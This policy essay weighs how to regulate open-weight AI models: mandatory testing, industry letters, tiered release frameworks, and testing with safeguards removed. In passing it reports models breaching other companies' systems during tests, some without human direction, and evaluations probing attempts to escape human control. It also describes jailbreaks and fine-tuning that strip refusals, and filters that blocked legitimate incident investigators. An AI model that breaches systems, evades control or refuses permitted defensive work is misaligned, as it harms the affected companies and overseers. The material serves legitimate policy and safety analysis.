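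Neither Harris nor Amodei shows that an exemption has ever led a company to publish a model, and there is reason to doubt that a small one would. A developer that publishes its weights gives up revenue because other companies can then sell access to the same model. Meta has kept licence terms that disqualify its Llama models from the EU's exemption for open-source models, which suggests that relief from some paperwork does not much affect its decisions. Escaping a test that could block a release would matter far more to a developer, so the premise that exemptions encourage publication is most plausible for the strictest version of the proposal.

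#### Weaker models can be left out

Harris and Anthropic would draw the line in very different places. Harris suggested several criteria, any one of which would bring a model under the rules, including a training cost above $100,000 and a size above 10 billion parameters. These limits would now cover a good deal of academic work. The largest K2-Horizon model, which comes from a university, takes up 758 gigabytes. Even at four bytes per parameter, it has about 190 billion parameters, or 19 times Harris's limit. Harris did, however, expect a standards body to adjust the figures over time.

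Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt almost every university and start-up, but it might also exempt some very capable open-weight models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close to the compute threshold, but even if it crossed it, the framework would cover DeepSeek only if the company also met one of the financial conditions. Exempting such models fits badly with Amodei's later call to test *all* sufficiently capable models.

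Anthropic says a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense than one based on compute. A capability threshold would cover dangerous models trained with little compute. However, someone would have to run at least a short test on a model to learn whether it was exempt, so small developers would still face some testing.

### Who tests, against what limit, and with which safeguards

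Amodei did not specify in his July statement who would run the tests. In June he had suggested government agencies or authorised private organisations, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. Anthropic's framework would have developers hire evaluators who have no financial interest in the developer. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic's October draft bill was looser because, as Hashim reported, it let evaluators certify themselves.

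Testers also need to be competent enough not to cause an accident. Nolan reported in August that Meta had become the third large AI company to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. An outside firm had misconfigured the test and given the model access to the internet.

The limit is just as unsettled. Under Anthropic's framework, a model would fail if it posed a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm. The October draft quantified that harm in deaths, injuries and dollars, but testers see only test results, such as a model completing 12 of 20 steps in a simulated attack. Somebody has to decide what those results imply about a real attack. According to Hashim, the draft would not let the Commerce Department set a standard for what counts as a safe model.

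It is also unclear whether the limit should stay fixed or move with the frontier. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, TheZvi argues that a model needs more regulation when it is more capable or closer to the frontier, but these criteria can conflict. With a fixed limit, more models need testing every year, while a limit that rises with the frontier could exempt a model that has the same dangerous ability that brought an earlier model under the rules.

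For open-weight models, the most important choice is how testers treat safeguards. A hosted model and an open-weight model might both have the capability to help with a biological weapon but normally refuse.

| What testers do with the safeguards | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them on and ask directly | Passes | Passes, though users can remove the safeguards later |
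| Switch them off | Fails | Fails |
| Attack them by the means open to a real misuser | Passes if they hold | Fails if fine-tuning removes them |

The lenient test does not account for the main difference between the models. Testing with the safeguards switched off treats both alike but would also block a hosted model that the developer can keep under control. Testing against a realistic attack comes closest to allowing the same remaining risk for both, and it is the hardest on open release.

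Under Anthropic's framework, models are assessed "as deployed", with active safeguards taken into account. The framework doesn't mention open-weight models, so it is unclear whether "as deployed" means the files the developer posted or what users could readily turn them into. SB 1047 was more explicit. Its text, quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, required developers to explain how their tests addressed the possibility that later modifications would give a model hazardous capabilities.

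Under the framework, outside evaluators would regularly review a company's latest risk report, but they might not examine a model until it was already in use. That would be too late for an open-weight model. Amodei's July statement does call for testing before release.

### A ban in effect

Critics reply that a test which closed models can pass and open models cannot is effectively a ban on open models. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, accused Amodei of advocating "what amounts to a ban". Mike Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Techdirt, 2026) makes a similar charge against Amodei's proposals as a whole, especially his call for a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Masnick argues that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety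 and only hampers cheaper competitors. But Amodei wants the crackdown mainly to stop authoritarian states from catching up with the United States, which no safety test would do.

The choices just described determine whether the test would amount to a ban. If testers left the safeguards on, most open models could probably pass. If testers could try to remove them by fine-tuning, an open model would pass only if it lacked the dangerous ability or its safeguards survived. Above some level of capability, perhaps no open model would pass. Because the best open models trail closed ones by months, they could reach a fixed limit soon after the closed models did.

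Some supporters accept this result. *Thoughts on SB 1047* agrees that the California bill would in effect ban the open release of models with hazardous capabilities, and considers this an acceptable drawback if lawmakers set the threshold well. Harris would allow the release of any open model whose developer could show that nobody could repurpose it for harm. Amodei is more hopeful. He points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one way to make open-weight models safer, and says testing should determine the outcome. That approach is fair only if open models have a realistic chance of passing, which nobody can judge until someone defines the test.

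### Large firms and long queues

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of pursuing regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. He also complains that a testing agency would work like the state offices that license American drivers, with models waiting in long queues while China moved ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Writing in Techdirt, Masnick does not oppose testing as such, but he warns that a legal mandate can turn it into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford.

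Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help their smaller rivals, by exempting firms with low revenue or spending and models behind the frontier. Kahn adds that regulated industries can stay competitive, citing the more than 3,000 restaurants in San Francisco that operate under food safety rules. He grants that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

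The exemptions resolve most of the objection for small firms with modest models, but less of it for a small firm whose model is good enough to challenge the leaders, if capability alone decides who must take the test. Kahn's restaurants also recover the cost of inspections from their customers, while a developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from the people who download them. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw that regulation could strengthen established companies, and suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

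A time limit would be the obvious way to reduce queues, and the White House framework already has one of 30 days. But lawmakers would then have to decide what happens if testers don't finish in time. Allowing the release anyway would be much riskier for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

### The proposer's interest

Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and open models compete with the access it sells. Amodei says that protection from competition has never been his goal, and notes that he opposes barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a ban that would have protected Anthropic. Ojha points out that Amodei made the same arguments for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead. Harris, who had no closed model to sell and had spent years in the open-source movement, reached much the same conclusion in 2023.

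The October draft bill complicates both sides' arguments in this dispute. A company seeking to shut out rivals would want demanding rules that only it could meet, yet Anthropic's draft was widely criticised as too weak. Under it, a court asked to block a model would have to consider the harm to the developer, users and the public from blocking it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft would not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. If so, the company was protecting itself from regulators more than from open-weight competitors. Mishcon de Reya thinks a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers is the right structure, but that AI companies should not set the threshold alone.

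## The case for open release by default

Three days before Amodei called for mandatory testing, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and organisations published an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Supporters of open release by default would let developers publish weights unless those seeking a restriction show that publication causes serious harm. Few of these supporters deny that publication carries risks, but they argue that restrictions can also make people less safe.

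### The July 2026 open letter

The launch version of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and lists 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the Linux Foundation. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft led the effort. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X.

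OpenAI joined the letter's original signatories within about a day. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed it among 32 signatories on 25 July. Google signed the same weekend, but Anthropic did not sign. The count reached 235 by 2 August, according to Willison, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) put it at more than 270 on 3 August. OpenAI's signature was unexpected because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position opposed to that of start-ups and advocates of open models.

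The signatories compare open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs most of the internet. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as an ordinary way to improve models, and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms", but do not say how much harm someone must demonstrate or to whom.

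Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that a company's business often predicts its position. Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips, while Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can run. OpenAI and Google don't fit the pattern, because they signed the letter even though they also sell mostly closed models. But they gave up little by signing, since the letter does not commit anyone to publish a model.

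### Outside scrutiny and single points of failure

The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while published weights let many researchers look for flaws. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) argues that a buyer with the weights can check whether a model inserts hidden weaknesses in the code it writes, or suppresses certain answers, before relying on it. Brooks is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and previously led public policy at Stability AI. Outsiders can also test a hosted model, but its developer can close their accounts or replace the model during testing, whereas someone with a copy can test the same version indefinitely.

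The comparison with open-source software holds only in part, because open weights help outsiders find flaws more than they help anyone repair them. A programmer who reads source code can often find the faulty line and send in a correction. A model's weights are billions of numbers, so researchers mostly find flaws by running the model rather than reading the weights, and fixing a flaw usually takes more training.

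The signatories also warn that a few closed services would become single points of failure. If many hospitals and banks depend on one hosted model, a break-in, an outage or a government order can affect all of them at once. The government's removal of Claude Fable 5 was such a case, and a copy on a customer's own machines would have kept running. Open weights do less to protect users from flaws in the model itself. Brooks counted more than 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and a flaw in the original could persist in many of them. Avoiding that risk requires several independently trained models, and therefore several developers who can afford to train one.

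### Prices and power

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, explains how open weights lower prices. Any company with servers can offer a published model to customers, and competition among these companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. That comparison does not separate savings due to open weights from savings due to cheaper development.

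The same competition reduces the developer's own revenue, so frontier models may go unpublished even where the law permits publication. Brooks concedes that perhaps only firms with other lucrative businesses will publish them, and possibly only for a time.

Howard (2023) made the argument about power before the letter did, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a critique of Anderljung and colleagues' proposals for standards and licences. He starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service. The developer's staff still have the full model and can use it to build better ones. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get the full model too.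 Rich companies and governments can train their own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million, and criminals can steal one, while everyone else has only the restricted service. Brooks calls a milder version of this outcome "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a handful of companies.

Howard's argument is most persuasive if AI becomes extremely powerful, but in that case misuse would also do the most damage. He does not show that concentrated power would be worse than misuse. Publishing weights also spreads power less evenly than he suggests, because a company with a huge data centre can run far more copies of a published model than a university can.

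Howard would regulate how people use AI instead of how developers build it. He would hold people liable for the harm they do with a model, and require disclosure and sometimes audits when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He thought there was time to learn before regulating further, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. That part of his case now looks weak, because three years after he wrote, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without human direction.

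### Whether openness favours defenders

Supporters of open weights often cite Hugging Face's response to that break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the models got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, staff needed a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, including real attack commands. They first tried hosted frontier models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed within the company.

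On 27 July Nvidia launched an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, and used the incident as its main example. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Hugging Face draws the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, and says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The attack also supports the signatories' claim that closed models are not inherently safe.

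The incident shows that defenders benefit from models they control, but attackers can download the same models, and one case is not enough to establish who gains more. Developers of closed models could also offer approved security teams a version with fewer refusals. That would solve blocked requests, although the teams would still have to send sensitive data to another company. They would also need approval before an attack began, and small organisations might not have it.

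According to Axios, Amodei accepts that open models can expand access, competition and customers' control, but disputes that they favour defenders. In the statement Anthropic published, he wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely, and gave biology as his main example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Software is easier to defend because a company that finds a flaw can send users worldwide a fix within hours.

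Howard and Brooks would reply that making a virus takes laboratory work as well as a model's answers, and that governments can control the equipment and materials. Securing every desktop machine that prints DNA, Howard writes, would be a big job, but a much smaller and less intrusive one than restricting the world's computers. Whether this is enough depends on how well the controls work. If Amodei is right that the materials are widely available, checks on suppliers would stop fewer attackers. Amodei wants pre-release testing to settle such questions, but testing a model can show only how much it helps an attacker, not how quickly a country could produce a vaccine.

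### The burden of proof

Brooks offers a general rule for deciding when to restrict open models. Governments should permit powerful ones by default, and restrict them only if two conditions hold:

1. The model poses an unacceptable risk, after weighing proven risks against benefits, and the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence.
2. No less costly measure would reduce the risk enough.

The second condition matters because people other than the developer can prevent harm. Companies that use a model can filter requests, banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can fix vulnerable software, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Under Brooks's rule, a government would have to show that such measures were not enough before it restricted publication. He would readily restrict tools designed for crime, but not a general-purpose technology.

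Brooks also objects that uncertain laws already discourage publication. If an open model crosses a compute threshold, its developer may become liable for what strangers do with it. Courts may then judge reasonable care by the practices of closed developers, who can monitor their users and cut off their access.

His rule depends heavily on the minimum level of confidence, which he does not specify. Suppose half the experts a government consults put the chance that a model will enable a disaster at 1 in 10,000, and the other half put it at 1 in 100. Brooks would not restrict the model yet, because the experts disagree. A more cautious official would average the estimates, which gives about 1 in 200. Averaging makes sense when the possible harm is enormous, but it lets the most alarmed experts largely determine the result. Both approaches require a judgment about how much risk to accept for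 the sake of the benefits.

Brooks wrote in August 2025, when the evidence was weaker. He relied on the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found it unclear whether AI helped cyberattackers more than defenders, or how much it would help anyone make a pandemic pathogen. He concluded that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is hard to maintain after the attack on Hugging Face, at least for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The evidence on hacking may now meet Brooks's first condition, which would leave the question of whether cheaper measures are enough.

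### Proof that comes too late

Brooks argues that nobody would accept restrictions on groceries, electricity or the web without compelling evidence of harm. But nobody can recall published weights, whereas a shop can withdraw contaminated food and a power company can repair a faulty line. If proof of harm emerges only after publication, regulators can prevent later releases but can't undo the one that caused the harm.

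Supporters of open release can reply that closed models may provide the proof earlier. In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, called the abilities of closed models good indicators of what open ones might later do. It recommended encouraging independent or government audits of certain closed models, and requiring them where appropriate and legally possible. If auditors found a dangerous ability in a closed model, a government could prepare defences or restrict publication before open models caught up. By the British estimate, it would have four to seven months to do so for hacking.

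This early warning works only while open models trail closed ones, and Brooks wants open models at the frontier. If a developer published the most capable model in the world, no earlier closed model would have revealed its dangers, so someone would have to examine the new model before release.

Howard points out that bad regulation can also be hard to undo, especially when companies profit from it. But a legislature can repeal a law, even if that takes decades.

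### Very large firms

Arguments for open release often cite start-ups and universities, but some of the largest technology companies would benefit too. In Tech Policy Press in August 2026, Mark MacCarthy criticised the exclusion of open models from the White House's review, using Meta as his example. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 breached another company's systems during a test, and it had been publicly available for nearly four weeks when Meta disclosed the breach. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason to excuse the new model from the same rigorous testing on that account.

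An exemption limited to small developers would avoid this problem, but few of them can afford to train frontier models, so it would not protect the releases that Brooks most wants. Supporters can also defend a default right to publish without seeking an exemption from testing. The July letter contains no request for such an exemption, and its signatories speak favourably of rigorous evaluation.

### Testing that supporters accept

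Brooks would accept a legal duty to test frontier models if it proved necessary. Developers would obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the results with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and record their reasons for releasing the model. He sees few good public-interest objections to this much transparency. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, whereas Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release.

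OpenAI did some of this voluntarily with gpt-oss. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, it delayed the release in July 2025 and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI published the weights after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Users have since made hundreds of versions with its refusals removed. No shared standard governed OpenAI's decision, and requiring developers only to record their reasons for a release would not create one.

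The Manhattan Institute paper goes further by making release depend on passing a test. Leading American developers want a safe harbour from antitrust law, meaning legal protection for cooperating with competitors on security. Felstead (2025) argues that such cooperation could make AI safer, but that companies may avoid it for fear that regulators will treat it as an agreement to limit output or divide the market. Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose that developers claiming the protection commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, but only after each model passes independent risk evaluations. They argue that regular releases would let other companies plan around American models, which now appear irregularly.

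A company that did not want the protection could keep its models closed, or publish them without an evaluation unless another law required one. Much would also depend on the standard for a "capable" model. A low standard would let developers qualify with old models that posed little danger and little competition to their paid services, while under a high one evaluators would find dangerous abilities more often and have to delay releases that the public had been promised.

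## The case for rules that depend on how a model is released

Amodei wants the same test for open and closed models, while Brooks would let developers decide after testing whether to publish. Others would put both kinds of model under one framework but set different tests and limits for each, because publishing a model changes who can use it and which safeguards still work. Tse and colleagues develop this view step by step in the voluntary framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026.

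Their framework adapts an earlier one that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory for frontier models in general. The earlier framework has "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. Once a model crosses a yellow line, its developer is supposed to check who its users are, filter what passes through its API and oversee where customers deploy the model. A developer that has published the model's weights can do none of this. Tse and colleagues therefore went through the earlier framework stage by stage, picked out the measures that need the developer's continuing control, and looked for substitutes that work before the weights are published or keep working afterwards.

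### Four dimensions of risk

Tse and colleagues judge a release by its deployment environment, its threat sources, the model's enabling capability and the resilience of society.

A model's deployment environment is the setting it runs in, including the rules and oversight there. A company that hosts a model can impose the same limits on every customer, although it sees only part of what they do with the answers. Published weights may end up in a hospital, a bank or a hobby project in any country, and a modified copy can become part of a critical system without the developer knowing.

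A threat source is anyone or anything that could set off the harm, such as a criminal or a flaw in training. Tse and colleagues divide the human sources into four groups by skill and resources. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on jailbreaks, which are published tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Skilled developers fine-tune the model with public tools on a single server. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it. The best-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. A company that hosts a model can try to keep some of these people out, but publishing the weights gives all of them access at once. The groups can also help each other, since one professional team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for ordinary users to run.

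Enabling capability covers the abilities that make a particular harm possible, especially those an attacker would otherwise lack. Testers can measure a hosted model as the company runs it, with its filters and monitoring. For published weights, Tse and colleagues want testers to measure how capable a well-resourced attacker could make the model by fine-tuning it.

Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It improves, for example, when DNA suppliers check their orders or companies patch software quickly. Open weights can also improve it by giving defenders a model they can adapt and run themselves, so resilience can be a reason to publish a model's weights.

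The environment, the threat sources and the model's capability together determine how much danger a release creates. A release crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model might be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable two years later. Capability limits are lower for open weights because publishing them makes the environment more permissive and adds threat sources, so a less capable model can create the same danger.

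### One set of weights, two results

Suppose a regulator scores models from 0 to 100 by how much they help a determined attacker, and sets a limit of 60. A developer's new model scores 40 when the developer hosts it with refusal training, a filter on requests and staff who suspend abusers. It scores 70 when testers remove the filter and fine-tune away the refusals.

| Release | Condition in the test | Score | Limit | Result |
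| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted service | Safeguards running | 40 | 60 | Pass |
| Published weights | Safeguards removed | 70 | 60 | Fail |

The weights are identical in both rows. The developer may sell access to the model but may publish the weights only if it brings the second score below 60, perhaps by training a new version without the dangerous material.

The limit is also the same, so the whole difference comes from the test. A regulator could instead leave the safeguards on in both tests and set a lower limit for publication. Removing the safeguards adds 30 points to this model's score, so a limit of 30 with safeguards on would be equivalent to 60 with them off, and the model would still fail with its score of 40. But another model might gain 5 points or 50, so a single lower limit would be too harsh on some models and too lenient on others. Testing without safeguards is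 therefore the better method, although it costs more.

Tse and colleagues recommend both worst-case testing and lower limits for open-weight models, but a regulator who applied both in full would count part of the danger twice. A model that scored only 50 with its safeguards removed would still fail under a limit of 30. A somewhat lower limit for open weights is reasonable, because the score measures how much help one attacker gets, and a host can close attackers' accounts while a publisher of open weights cannot. That might justify a limit of 50 for open-weight models tested without safeguards, but hardly one of 30.

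OpenAI ran the kind of test in the second row when it subjected gpt-oss to malicious fine-tuning before publication. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level for both biological and cyber misuse. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, though it may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

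### Green, yellow and red

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after safeguards.

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision on the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm | Publish, with documentation and follow-up |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, to approved users only, or through an API |
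| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A closed developer can release a yellow model to the public and control the risk with identity checks and filters. An open-weight developer has to hold back full publication of a yellow model, at least for a while. The framework calls for a new assessment whenever the way a model is released changes, so a green result for a hosted service would not carry over to the weights. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, everyone other than the developer has to respond.

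Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them would go through standard tests. One well below them would get only a simplified evaluation, with the developer community and industry largely governing themselves. The proposal is intended to spare the great majority of open models, which pose little danger.

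They do not say how far behind "well below" is, and the distance is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Comparing a model with the frontier can also mislead, because a dangerous ability stays dangerous when a better model appears. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to trusted defenders. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported similarly strong abilities in Z.AI's open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Once closed models are far enough ahead, the next open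 model of that strength could qualify for the lightest treatment, even if much of the software it can attack is still unrepaired. A sound rule would need a fixed limit on dangerous abilities as well as the comparison.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their practical example. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes this caution to the model's hacking ability, which "developed faster than we expected". Z.AI had built the model by training GLM-5.2 further. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, though two leading closed models scored above 76.

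Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.AI also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects. Defenders could start work on these, but two weeks is a short time for volunteers to write fixes and for everyone else to install them.

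Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* that the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. Such firms could filter requests and suspend abusers. The licence does not require a review from someone who runs a private copy, whose use nobody else monitors.

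Z.AI announced the length of the delay before testing ended. It could presumably have extended the delay after a bad result, but Tse and colleagues do not say what result would have kept the weights private or which zone the model belonged in. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

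Z.AI's safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the refusal training is part of the weights. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques did not work against Anthropic's protected models. Fasano and colleagues published these results for Anthropic, a competitor, but they agree with Tse and colleagues' own warning that refusal training is easy to undo.

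By 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco's report of an analysis by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. This is mildly reassuring, but the weights had been public for less than six weeks, and attackers rarely announce which model they used.

### Other proposals for tiers and stages

*Beyond the Binary*, which the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels published in July 2025, would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Brooks would put it on the government. Developers would publish advanced models only with credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated effectively. An article in Transformer makes the same proposal using tiers based on capability. Evaluators would decide whether models in each tier can be released safely under current conditions or need further safeguards, and more advanced models would face stricter conditions.

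The case for tiers rests partly on the wide variation among open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others. A single rule for all open-weight models would treat a small model made for a phone the same as one near the frontier.

The American company Thinking Machines Lab would also assess the society that receives the model. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, proposes widening access in steps and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. Defenders would be able to use the model early, then fine-tune it on the company's servers. Vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings, and the public would get monitored access before the company published any weights. The process may not end in publication, but a model that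 the company holds back may become safe to publish as defences improve.

Hosted fine-tuning is a useful intermediate step because customers can adapt a model while the company hosting it still monitors them and can cut off their access. Thinking Machines provides such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this step.

Before publishing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines tested them internally and gave four outside organisations early access to look for dangers such as help with weapons and attempts to escape human control. It also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no more dangerous than open-weight models already available, and the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. That comparison is reasonable for one release, but Tse and colleagues warn that a series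 of small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. Each model that passes also joins the set of models with which the next one is compared.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluations, mostly designed for closed models, do not account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four criteria for evaluations that account for these risks. Of 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, one met all four criteria, and most met none.

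### Unequal treatment

Open-weight developers can object that these rules put them at a disadvantage. In the invented example, the rules let a company sell a model but forbid a university to give away the same weights. The harder test is also expensive, because testers have to fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

Supporters reply that the rules treat developers differently to hold them to the same remaining risk. EU law offers some support for this view. RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* explains that the EU principle of proportionality requires regulators to fit their actions to their aims. A greater risk can therefore justify a more demanding test. The principle also protects open-weight developers, because an evaluation must yield meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden.

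The reply works only for risks that increase when a model's weights are published. Tse and colleagues do not count loss of control as one of these, so on their reasoning a law should not set a lower limit for open weights to address it. They also expect that limits for open models could rise over time if the models' users become good at finding and reporting threats. The university in the example would still be worse off, because a hosted service would not suit users who need their own copy of the model.

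### Limits without numbers

The hypothetical regulator had a limit of 60, but Tse and colleagues give no such figure. They recommend an overall judgment across the four dimensions but offer no method for weighing a gain in resilience against a gain in capability. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet decided what evidence would justify each step towards publication, or what should stop the process.

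Supporters can answer that the direction of a rule is useful before anyone has agreed on the numbers. A developer can already test its model with the safeguards removed and compare the result with its own limit for hosted models. Early figures would probably be wrong anyway, because the tests are so uncertain. This is a fair defence of voluntary guidance, but a law needs a fixed limit. Tse and colleagues accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on their tolerance for risk. As a result, according to *Beyond the Binary*, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A regulator could not fine either company until someone had set the limit.

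### Developers as rule-makers

Z.AI helped write the framework that presents Z.AI's own release as an example of good practice. OpenAI likewise designed the test that gpt-oss passed and chose the risk level that counted as failing.

Outside reviewers can correct some of this. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method OpenAI used to fine-tune gpt-oss for misuse, but did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Concordia AI went further in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers an open-weight model. It designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek paid a fee that did not depend on the findings, and could not revise or veto the report. But the report appeared in late November, and Z.AI had already compared GLM-5.3 with the DeepSeek model in August, so the published findings came too late for anyone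 to use before release.

These reviews show that outside scrutiny is practical, but each took place because a developer agreed to it. The record that Paskov and colleagues compiled suggests that most developers will not do the necessary tests voluntarily. Developers know their models best and can reasonably help design the tests, but a public body would have to set the limits and decide who does the testing to make the limits binding on a company that dislikes them.

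### Stolen weights

A closed model's higher limit depends on its weights staying closed. In the invented example, a thief who copied the hosted model would have a model that scores 70, though the regulator approved it at 40. Tse and colleagues concede that the higher limit for closed models assumes effective internal governance. Staff can also run a closed model without its usual safeguards, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

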